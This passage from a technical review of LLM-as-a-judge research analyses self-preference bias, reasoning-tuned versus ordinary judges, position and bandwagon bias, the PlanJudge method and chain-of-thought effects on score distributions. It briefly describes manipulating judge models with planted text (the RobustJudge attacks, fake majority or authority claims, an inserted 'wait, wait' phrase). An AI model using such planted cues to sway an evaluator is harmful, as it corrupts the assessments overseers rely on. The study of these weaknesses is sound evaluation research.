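A positive score means that the judge gives its own answers more wins than the gold judges do. The gold judges are only a rough standard. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%.

By this measure, larger judges favour their own answers less. *Beyond the Surface* paired Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model, and models above 7B were much less biased than the smaller ones. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against the same Llama model, slightly less than the 54.5% the gold judges gave them.

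Reasoning-tuned judges did no better than ordinary ones. Of three judges built on Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model had a DBG score of 2.6 points, the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 4.8, and QwQ-32B, which also writes long reasoning, had 0.6. With 500 questions, the gap between the first two is only about 11 verdicts. QwQ's low score is partly a ceiling effect, because the gold judges gave it 92.4% of the wins and its score could not have exceeded 7.6 points.

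The same arithmetic inflates the scores of weak models. Suppose a judge picks winners at random and its own answers should win 10% of the time. It awards itself 50% of the wins and gets a DBG score of 40 points, although it has no preference for itself. That is close to the 0.5B model's score.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

The harmful propensity has the same weakness, since a judge can pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adds a control. On a question where the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, the judge's answer is replaced with one from another model that also lost. If the judge favours the substitute just as strongly, its error was due to poor judging, not self-preference.

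Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer $a$ to the opponent's better answer. Then

$$\text{excess self-preference} = \text{average of } \left[\,p(\text{own answer}) - p(\text{substitute})\,\right]$$

over the questions that both models got wrong. If several substitutes are available for a question, their probabilities are averaged. Roytburg and colleagues call the comparison an evaluator quality baseline. It does for self-preference what the consistency rate does for an injected cue, by measuring how often the error would have happened anyway.

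On MATH500, the control removed most of the effect. Of the eleven judges from the 2025 experiment, seven had an excess of zero or less, and only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had a statistically significant positive excess. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers, but this 20-point difference comes from only 20 examples. Across all nine datasets in the study, the control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference.

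The signal remained clearer on MMLU, where seven of the eleven judges showed a significant excess. The excess also grew with model size. It was 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points for the Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B, and it rose from −12.6 points for the 3B Llama model to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may lead models to prefer certain ways of arguing, which then affects their verdicts. The pattern did not hold when GPT-4 compared news summaries. Its excess was −18 and −23 points on two datasets, so it was harder on its own inferior summaries than on those of other models.

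They also applied the control to the answers and gold verdicts from *Beyond the Surface*, and the results help explain why the first two measures lead to opposite conclusions. In the table, the opponent is always Llama-3.1-70B, and the third column is the second column minus the excess.

| Judge | Probability for its own losing answer | Probability for a substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
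| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 judge does no better than guessing. Larger judges are better at rejecting inferior answers, both their own and other models', but they improve faster on other models' answers. They therefore make fewer errors in their own favour, as the DBG score indicates, but a larger share of the remaining error depends on whose answer it is.

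The control is imperfect because two losing answers need not be equally bad. A strong model's wrong answer may be nearly right or very persuasive while a weaker model's is obviously wrong, and a fair judge would also treat them differently. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by limiting the substitutes to the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the excess in large models may therefore reflect a difference in answer quality.

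The control also makes the benefit of chain of thought less certain. On MMLU, the excess was lower with chain of thought for all five judges tested, falling from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B, for example. On MBPP+ it was lower for four of the five. But on MATH500 it was higher for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The comparison is rough because the runs with chain of thought included many more examples. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reduces self-preference in some cases but not reliably.

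### What holds under all three measures

The harmful propensity measures how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong, the DBG score measures its undeserved wins minus its undeserved losses, and the excess shows whether it matters that the wrong answer was its own. A judge that guesses looks bad on the first two measures but unbiased on the third. A strong judge can favour itself when it is wrong and still have a DBG score near zero, either because it is rarely wrong or because it also undervalues some of its good answers.

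Stronger judges give themselves fewer undeserved wins in total. In the MMLU data of Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B's answer was the wrong one in 173 examples, and Qwen2.5-72B's in 50. The average probability that each model gave its own wrong answer was 54% for the small model and 62% for the large one. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of examples yields about 93 undeserved wins for the small model and 31 for the large one.

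Qwen2.5-32B also shows some self-preference on all three measures, although its DBG score is small. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that stronger models are more likely to favour their own wrong answers. The MMLU results fit this claim, but on AlpacaEval the larger Qwen2.5 judges were less likely to pick their own losing answers, and on MATH500 the large Llama models showed no excess.

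### Judges from 2025 and 2026

The judges in these three studies are mostly models from 2024. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests newer judges and turns the harmful propensity into a ratio. The judges saw one program at a time and predicted whether it would pass each test in a set. The ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failing programs, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

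GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its predictions correct. Since it rarely passed other models' failing programs, even a modest number of errors on its own programs could produce a large ratio. Difficulty explains only part of the effect. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. A model that overlooks a special case when writing a program may well overlook it again when checking the program.

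Other strong judges had much lower ratios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and the ratios for the Qwen3 models fell with size, from 2.2 at 4B to 1.1 at 30B and 0.8 at 235B. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, most ratios were close to 1, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference. They also found that self-preference was much worse in pairwise comparison than when the judge saw one answer at a time.

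Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for answer quality in another way. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models, and each model then compared its own answers with others that had nearly the same score. Self-preference was measured as how often a judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it picked the other model's answer in both. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were near zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +23 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −23, so a strong model can lean either way. Llama-3.2-3B's score near zero is not good evidence of impartiality, because it picked the same answer in both orders so rarely that it had almost no chance to show a preference.

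Studies disagree on whether hiding the source of an answer stops judges from favouring their own. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told the source. Labels alone, true or false, raised the scores of items marked as the judge's own and lowered the scores of items marked as another's. Their judges rated selections instead of written text, so there was little familiar style to recognise. The two results could both hold if judges favour text that resembles their own writing as well as items labelled as theirs, because hiding names removes only the label.

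## Reasoning-tuned models compared with ordinary models as judges

Reasoning-tuned judges are usually more accurate than ordinary ones. The evidence on bias is mixed, and a careless choice of models to compare can make reasoning seem to increase or reduce it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. GPT-5.4, which they class as a thinking model, was off by 8.3 percentage points and the older GPT-4o by 4.5, which suggests that reasoning makes position bias worse. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, another thinking model, was off by 3.8 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 5.7, which suggests that reasoning reduces it.

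The models in these comparisons differ in age and training data as well as in reasoning. Comparing two models from the same base or series removes many of those differences, but reasoning training may also change a model's style or knowledge. Switching a thinking mode on or off keeps the weights the same, but the setting works differently in different models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models judged moral scenarios with thinking off and on. With thinking on, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so a finding about one model's thinking mode may not carry over to another's.

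### Higher accuracy, lower scores on BiasBench

In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared four matched pairs of reasoning and ordinary models. They used only open models because it is unclear how the reasoning and ordinary versions of closed models are related. BiasBench is their name for EvalBiasBench, the handmade set from Park and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary model first.

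| Matched pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 89.74, 91.18 | 84.19, 80.48 | 76.49, 79.00 | 81.25, 65.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 89.31, 91.05 | 60.40, 79.75 | 67.71, 79.31 | 82.50, 67.50 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, Thinking | 89.88, 92.01 | 74.00, 83.87 | 59.25, 83.07 | 81.25, 77.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct, Thinking | 88.96, 92.90 | 79.45, 82.42 | 64.55, 77.55 | 80.00, 75.00 |

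The reasoning-tuned judge is more accurate in all four pairs on RewardBench and LLMBar, and in three of the four on JudgeBench. The gains are largest in mathematics and coding. In the fourth JudgeBench pair, R1 does worse than V3 because it is less accurate on knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a training method that makes R1 more prone to hallucination. On BiasBench, the reasoning-tuned judge does worse in all four pairs.

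Reasoning must help against some kinds of misleading answer and hurt against others, because LLMBar, where it helps, is also full of deceptive pairs. Most of the LLMBar scores match a whole number of correct answers out of the 319 pairs whose wrong answers tend to be more polished. V3's 76.49%, for example, is 244 of 319.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges follow instructions about what to judge. They chose pairs of answers in which one was better overall and the other was better on a single dimension, such as helpfulness. Each judge compared the answers twice, once on overall quality and once on that dimension alone. When R1 got the first comparison right, it correctly switched to the other answer in the second 95% of the time, compared with 88% for V3. The reasoning-tuned judge switched more often than the ordinary one in all four pairs of models.

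Their claim that reasoning-tuned judges are more robust against attacks is less well supported. It rests on RobustJudge, a benchmark of attacks that plant text in an answer to manipulate the verdict. A lower score is better, and the reasoning-tuned judge had the lower average in three of the four pairs, all except QwQ's. But the reasoning-tuned judges also scored lower when there was no attack. The attacks raised R1's score by an average of 0.29 and V3's by 0.18, and they did not clearly raise the ordinary judge's score more in any pair. The reasoning-tuned judges may just rate bad answers lower, so an attack has to raise the score further to succeed.

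### Which items the reasoning-tuned judges get wrong

The BiasBench scores fit a test with 80 items, the number that Park and colleagues report. Each item is then worth 1.25 points, and all eight scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts. V3 got 65 right and R1 got 52. Huang and colleagues also report percentages by category for the two older pairs, and these match whole numbers too:

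| Misleading feature of the wrong answer | Items | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is longer | 17 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| It contains specific-sounding details | 14 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| It continues the input text instead of following the instruction | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| It invents a text that the user forgot to include | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| It repeats familiar knowledge that does not fit the request | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
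| It answers a question inside the input text | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 65 | 52 | 66 | 54 |

With only 80 items, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 points for V3 and ±10 for R1. The drops of 13 and 12 items in the older pairs are probably real, but the drops of 3 and 4 items in the Qwen3 pairs could easily be chance. All four pairs moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. But all the judges saw the same items, so a few odd ones could have affected every pair.

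All of R1's loss and nine of QwQ's twelve lost items come from the first three categories. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning-tuned judges often going through a list of criteria, where an answer can gain points for length or concreteness. Suppose a judge gives marks out of ten for correctness, completeness, detail and structure. A short right answer gets 10, 5, 4 and 6, a total of 25. A long wrong answer gets 3, 8, 9 and 8, a total of 28, and wins. A judge that scored only correctness would have picked the short answer.

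This explanation is plausible for length and detail, but less so for the third category. An answer that continues a story instead of, say, summarising it fails the instruction, and Huang and colleagues say that reasoning-tuned judges spot such failures well in LLMBar. Yet R1 got only 5 of these 12 items right, while V3 got 10. Length is unlikely to be the reason, because Park and colleagues edited the answers in every category except length so that neither was more than twice as long as the other. Their own test judge had performed well on wrong answers up to about that ratio. Huang and colleagues did not test their explanation, for example by counting the criteria in the judges' reasoning and checking whether longer lists led to more errors.

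The result is more surprising given how the items were selected. Park and colleagues started from cases that the ordinary judges of 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, got wrong, so the set should be unusually hard for ordinary models. However, the set has no neutral version of each pair, so a wrong verdict does not prove that the misleading feature caused the error.

### False majorities and irrelevant remarks

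Wang and colleagues added the misleading cues themselves, so they have a neutral version of each pair of answers. They tested GPT-4o and two matched pairs of models: DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and Llama 3.3 70B with its version distilled from R1. Four datasets contained pairs of answers with a known preference, and four contained factual questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options each. They tested for bandwagon, authority and position bias, and for distraction by an irrelevant sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend".

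In the test for bandwagon bias, the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to this, and cite R1's fall in accuracy from 73% to 37% on the Emerton dataset. But V3 fell further, from 70% to 25%. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points on all four preference datasets.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
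|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| Distilled Llama | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

R1 lost less than V3 on every dataset, and the distilled Llama lost less than Llama 3.3 on three of four. The most robust judge by far was an ordinary model, GPT-4o, but the study did not include a reasoning-tuned counterpart. The matched pairs therefore contradict the headline claim, but they support the weaker claim that reasoning does not make a judge robust, since R1 still lost between 13 and 36 points.

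Distraction gave a similar result. When the irrelevant sentence was about the right answer, accuracy on Emerton fell from 70% to 40% for V3 and from 80% to 60% for Llama 3.3. The reasoning models lost less, with R1 falling from 68% to 56% and the distilled Llama from 78% to 74%.

On factual questions, the two pairs gave opposite results. R1 kept more of its verdicts than V3 in all four subjects, both after a false majority claim and after a false appeal to authority. When a fake authority endorsed a wrong answer in mathematics, R1 kept 92% of its verdicts and V3 kept 51%. But the distilled Llama kept fewer verdicts than Llama 3.3 in all four subjects after a majority claim, and in three of four after an appeal to authority.

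Knowledge could explain this. Without a cue, R1 got between 92% and 97% of the mathematics questions right, and a judge that can solve the problem should be less swayed by majority opinion. The distilled Llama got between 37% and 57% right, about the same as Llama 3.3. Some of the distilled Llama's changes may also be random, because it was often guessing among ten options at a temperature of 0.7, and Wang and colleagues did not report a consistency rate.

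### A preference for the later answer

Wang and colleagues also find that reasoning models favour the answer in the last position. On the four preference datasets, R1 was more accurate when the right answer came second, by an average of 11 points and by 25 points on Emerton. V3, its ordinary counterpart, favoured the second position much more strongly, by an average of about 35 points. Its accuracy on Emerton was 93% when the right answer came second and 39% when it came first. The distilled Llama favoured the second position by an average of only 5 points. The bias therefore seems specific to DeepSeek's models, and it is weaker in R1 than in V3.

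Position may also explain why a judge's accuracy without any cue varies between tests. V3's accuracy on Emerton without a cue is 70% in the bandwagon test, 54% in the authority test, 65% in the position test and 70% in the distraction test. R1's accuracy on chemistry ranges from 76% to 95%. The judge and dataset should have been the same in each test, although the questions may have differed. For a judge with V3's order effect, the mix of positions alone could produce such a spread. V3's accuracy would be 54% if 28% of the right answers came second, and 70% if 57% did. A fall in accuracy within one test is still meaningful when both runs used the same pairs in the same order, but accuracy in one test is a poor guide to accuracy in another.

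Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat the last answer as a conclusion and the text before it as the reasoning behind it, because their training data typically put long reasoning before a final answer. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers and measured position bias again in the DeepSeek models. The phrase pushed verdicts further towards the second answer, an effect they call superficial reflection bias. V3 showed a similar pattern, which they attribute to training data it shares with R1.

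A judge might, however, read the phrase as a retraction of the first answer, since someone who gives an answer, says "wait" and gives another has usually changed their mind. Inserting a neutral phrase of the same length instead would show how much of the effect comes from the apparent reflection.

*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same researchers, extended the test to 17 models. The wrong answer always came second, and the inserted phrases included "wait wait" and "Let me think." On preference pairs, the phrases lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the worst cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.79 to 0.65. On factual questions, the drop was typically 2 to 9 points. Ordinary models had a robustness rate about 10% higher than reasoning-tuned ones. In another test, the researchers added a fake argument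 for the wrong answer after both options. Reasoning-tuned judges were then more robust on factual questions, while ordinary judges were more robust on preference pairs.

This is better evidence that reasoning training can create a weakness, because the cue imitates the model's own reasoning. A "wait" cue could make R1 and QwQ express confidence instead of doubt in their reasoning, although this observation comes from case studies. Like the earlier study, this one does not control for random changes, which may account for some of the gap.

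### The same model with thinking off and on

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off and on, so the weights were the same in both conditions. They drew 1,000 examples from RewardBench and measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a change to the prompt. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of the answers. For most other biases, they added a sentence saying, for example, that 90% of people preferred one answer, that a named model or a human expert wrote it, or that its author belonged to a certain demographic group. For verbosity bias, they had a stronger model lengthen the worse answer.

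| Change to the prompt | Verdicts unchanged, thinking off | Verdicts unchanged, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped positions | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Majority claim | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Named author | 91.20% | 93.24% |
| Demographic group | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.19% | 93.76% |
| Longer worse answer | 73.86% | 83.48% |

Thinking made the judge more consistent on every test, but the improvement when the answers were swapped varied widely by task. It was 20 points on RewardBench's reasoning problems, 7 on harder chat, 4 on safety and zero on ordinary chat, where the judge kept 95.25% of its verdicts with or without thinking. Thinking also improved accuracy most on the reasoning problems. This is what one would expect if thinking makes the judge better at recognizing the better answer, as in the ten-pair example, without making it less biased.

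Some of the improvement may come from fewer random changes in verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues did not report a consistency rate, but the irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, can serve as a rough control. A majority claim changed verdicts more often than an irrelevant sentence did, by 2.6 points with thinking off and 2.0 points with thinking on. By this standard, thinking barely affected bandwagon bias. For swapped positions, the difference fell from 5.8 to 2.5 points, so position bias still decreased somewhat.

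The same correction shrinks the result for verbosity. Jayarao and colleagues tested verbosity only on harder chat and reasoning problems, where an irrelevant sentence left 84.3% of verdicts unchanged with thinking off and 92.8% with thinking on. Making the worse answer longer changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, by 10.4 percentage points with thinking off and 9.3 with thinking on. The correction is crude, since an irrelevant sentence may itself distract the judge and the verbosity test used only examples with a verifiable answer. But it suggests that the ten-point improvement is mostly a general gain in stability.

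### How reasoning can both help and hurt with length

On BiasBench, R1 and QwQ were misled by longer answers more often than their ordinary counterparts were. On a different test, Qwen3-4B handled longer answers better with thinking on. These results can both be right because the tests pose different problems.

In the test by Jayarao and colleagues, the longer answer is a verifiably worse answer with padding added. If a judge can solve a mathematics problem, extra words around a wrong solution need not affect its verdict. With thinking on, the judge kept 95% of its verdicts on reasoning problems after the padding, but only 72% on harder chat prompts. In BiasBench, the longer answer usually has different content, and the judge has to recognise that this content is not what the user asked for. A judge that scores completeness and detail separately may then reason its way to the wrong choice.

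The measures also differ, since BiasBench counts correct verdicts and Jayarao and colleagues count unchanged ones, which can be wrong both times. BiasBench also compares models with different training, so the cause could be something that R1 and QwQ learned along with reasoning, such as a preference for thorough answers. Running Qwen3-4B on BiasBench with thinking off and on would help separate these possibilities.

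Length may matter less in everyday comparisons than in either test. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, reasoning or not, on pairs from MT-Bench. This does not rule out a length bias, because they did not hold answer quality constant. They also used only one pairwise prompt.

### PlanJudge: writing an evaluation plan first

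If a reasoning-tuned judge errs by giving every criterion equal weight, telling it which criteria matter most might help. In the example with four marks, counting correctness three times gives the short right answer 45 points and the long wrong one 34. Huang and colleagues based their PlanJudge method on this idea, hoping to use reasoning-tuned judges' skill at following instructions. The judge gets an evaluation plan, then follows it step by step to compare the answers. PlanJudge requires no further training, unlike the method in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains judges to plan.

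There are three variants. In the heuristic variant, people write a fixed plan for each type of problem. In the self-synthesised variant, the judge writes its own plan after reading the question and a description of the task's domain, but before seeing the answers. The combined variant uses both sources. The table gives percentage accuracy on BiasBench.

| Judge | No plan | Heuristic | Self-synthesised | Combined |
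|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

With the combined plan, R1 got 78 of the 80 items right instead of 52. The plan also raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points on LLMBar and by 0.4 to 3.4 points on RewardBench. Ordinary judges benefited as well. With combined plans, V3 was slightly more accurate than R1 on all three benchmarks, so a good plan may give a judge much of the benefit of reasoning training. Two of the scores, 92.11 and 93.59, are impossible with 80 items but match 70 of 76 and 73 of 78, perhaps because the judges gave no readable verdict on the rest.

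### Do the plans contain the answers?

A judge's near-perfect score on a test of traps is less impressive if its plan describes the traps. Huang and colleagues print heuristic plans for RewardBench, one for each of its four categories. Under the plan for ordinary chat, the better answer is comprehensive and detailed, the worse one is "typically brief", and the judge should put completeness, clarity and usefulness above "mere brevity". That describes the right answers in that category well, but elsewhere it would be an instruction to favour length.

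If the BiasBench plans are equally specific, with one for each misleading feature, they would warn the judge about the feature that each item tests. A judge could then score highly by following the hint, without being better prepared for a bias that the plans don't describe. Huang and colleagues do not print these plans, so this remains a suspicion. It is consistent with the BiasBench results for V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Both models improved with hand-written plans, but with self-synthesised plans V3's score did not change and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 7.5 points.

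The self-synthesised plans are therefore the better test of planning itself. They raised R1's and QwQ's scores by 16.25 points each, to roughly where V3 and Qwen2.5-32B were without any plan. That improvement would still be useful, but two other things could have contributed to it. The prompt for carrying out a plan includes a warning not to let length influence the verdict, which may account for part of the gain. The description of the domain may also contain hints. Huang and colleagues print the same planning prompt for the self-synthesised and combined variants, so the hand-written advice in the combined variant presumably enters through that description.

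A stricter experiment would give the same warning about length to judges with and without a plan, and have people write the plans before they know which biases the test contains. Saha and colleagues have a broader objection to hand-designed criteria. They argue that nobody yet knows what good reasoning about a verdict should include, so a fixed list may leave out something important.

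## What happens when a judge writes out its reasoning first

Prompting a judge for a chain of thought takes far fewer resources than training it to reason, but it does not reliably make the judge more accurate or less biased. Small models often need a chain of thought to say which of two answers is better, though it tends to make them worse at scoring single answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. When a judge writes an explanation before its score, the score therefore depends on that explanation as well as on the question and the answer. If the explanation starts by praising the answer's clarity, the next sentences will probably also be favorable, and a low score becomes unlikely. The judge might instead have started by pointing out a missing step and given a lower score, but each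 run follows only one line of argument.

### The distribution behind a score

Just before a judge writes a score, it has a probability for every score it could give. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare ways of using these probabilities. If $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, two simple summaries are

$$\text{mode} = \arg\max_s\, p(s), \qquad \text{mean} = \sum_s s \cdot p(s).$$

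The mode is the most likely score, which is what a judge writes when the sampling temperature is zero. The mean weights every score by its probability. Suppose a judge scores two answers separately:

| Answer | $p(6)$ | $p(7)$ | $p(8)$ | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 7 | 6.55 |

The answers tie at 7 by the mode, but A ranks first by the mean because the judge nearly gave A an 8 and B a 6.

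Yes-or-no verdicts lose information in the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes the probability of a yes as

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q(\text{yes})}{q(\text{yes}) + q(\text{no})},$$

where $q$ adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the verdict. A judge that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure will both usually write "yes". According to *TrustJudge* (2025), this kind of loss is also a main reason why a judge's scores can conflict with its pairwise verdicts.

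Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically to evaluate. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9 on RewardBench and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs where the human raters all agreed. Ties counted as half right. The mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat the single score a judge writes.

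A finer scale does not make the mode more accurate. When Llama-3.1-8B scored from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, its mode still tied 24% of RewardBench pairs, and its accuracy stayed at 72%. One likely reason is that models prefer round numbers. In one test on the finer scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for each adjacent number.

### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

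Let $z$ be the explanation that the judge writes. Over all the explanations it might write, the probability of a score is

$$p(s) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(s \mid z).$$

A single run contains only one explanation, so it shows $p(s \mid z)$ and not $p(s)$. The total spread has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(s \mid z)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z]\big).$$

When a judge writes out its reasoning first, its uncertainty about the verdict has two parts. One is the doubt that remains after it has written an explanation. The other is the disagreement between the explanations it could have written, which a single run does not show. Wang, Zhang and Choi call the resulting loss of spread "sharpening".

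In the example, suppose the judge has a 55% chance of explaining A's score by a missing source, which leads to a 7, and a 45% chance of explaining it by a clear illustration, which leads to an 8. At temperature zero it always writes the first explanation, and then gives 7 a probability of 0.99 and 8 a probability of 0.01, so A's mean is 7.01. If the same happens to B, its mean is 6.99, and the gap shrinks from 0.90 to 0.02 points. Averaging the scores from many sampled explanations could restore the lost spread, but it would take many times more computation, and Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test it.

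They did measure the sharpening when judges scored one RewardBench answer at a time. A short explanation reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution from about 0.82 to 0.31 points on the nine-point scale, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.81 to 0.48. This need not be harmful, because a judge that has worked out the right answer should be more certain. But small judges became less accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench for pointwise scoring with the mean.

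| Judge | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of the 40 cases in the full comparison, which covered the four judges, two scoring formats and five sets of pairs. The losses in accuracy from reasoning were mostly among the small models. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, reasoning helped on three of the five sets.

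Two results suggest that reasoning lowers accuracy mainly by narrowing the judge's distribution over scores. First, removing the reasoning raised accuracy in pointwise scoring on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with the mean of that distribution, but only 1.4 points with the mode, which ignores spread. Second, breaking ties seems to account for most of the mean's advantage over the mode for Llama-3.1-8B. Without reasoning, the mode tied 35% of pairs, and the mean ranked 69% of those correctly. With reasoning, the mode tied 27%, and the mean ranked 60% of those correctly. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking ties should give the mean an advantage of about 6.7 points without reasoning and 2.7 with it, close to the actual 7.1 and 3.1.

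Lost spread does not explain all of the harm, because the mode also became slightly more accurate when the small models skipped the explanation. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, where an explanation should be most useful, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.9% without one. The prompt asked only for a short explanation, which may have left little room to check a solution. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one reasoning prompt for each format, and a better one might do less harm.

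*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found better results from chain of thought with larger judges. A prompt that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%, and its agreement with human raters on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%. The other four judges, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models, gained at most 4 points on LLMBar and 2 on MT-Bench, and none of these gains was statistically significant. The baseline prompt also asked for some reasoning, so the test compares more explicit reasoning with less. It used only the judges' written verdicts, so it could not detect any information lost from the distribution over possible verdicts.

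Step-by-step analysis also weakened a bias towards formatting. Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting such as headings and lists, and measured the bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. This difference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method in the study reduced verbosity bias in all the judges.

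The kind of reasoning can also matter. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 66.5% to 70.5% with step-by-step analysis, but fell to 58.5% when the model had to score each answer on five criteria, including completeness and clarity. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that lists of criteria let a polished answer make up for a basic failure. However, the criteria changed the other judges' accuracy by no more than 2 points.

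### Why small models still need reasoning to compare two answers

Small judges did better with reasoning when they had to directly pick the better of two answers, a format called pairwise ranking. The table gives accuracy for this format in per cent, again from Wang, Zhang and Choi. In each cell, the figure with reasoning comes first.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6, 90.5 | 87.3, 85.9 |
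| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2, 68.6 | 80.0, 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9, 59.1 | 73.5, 65.5 |
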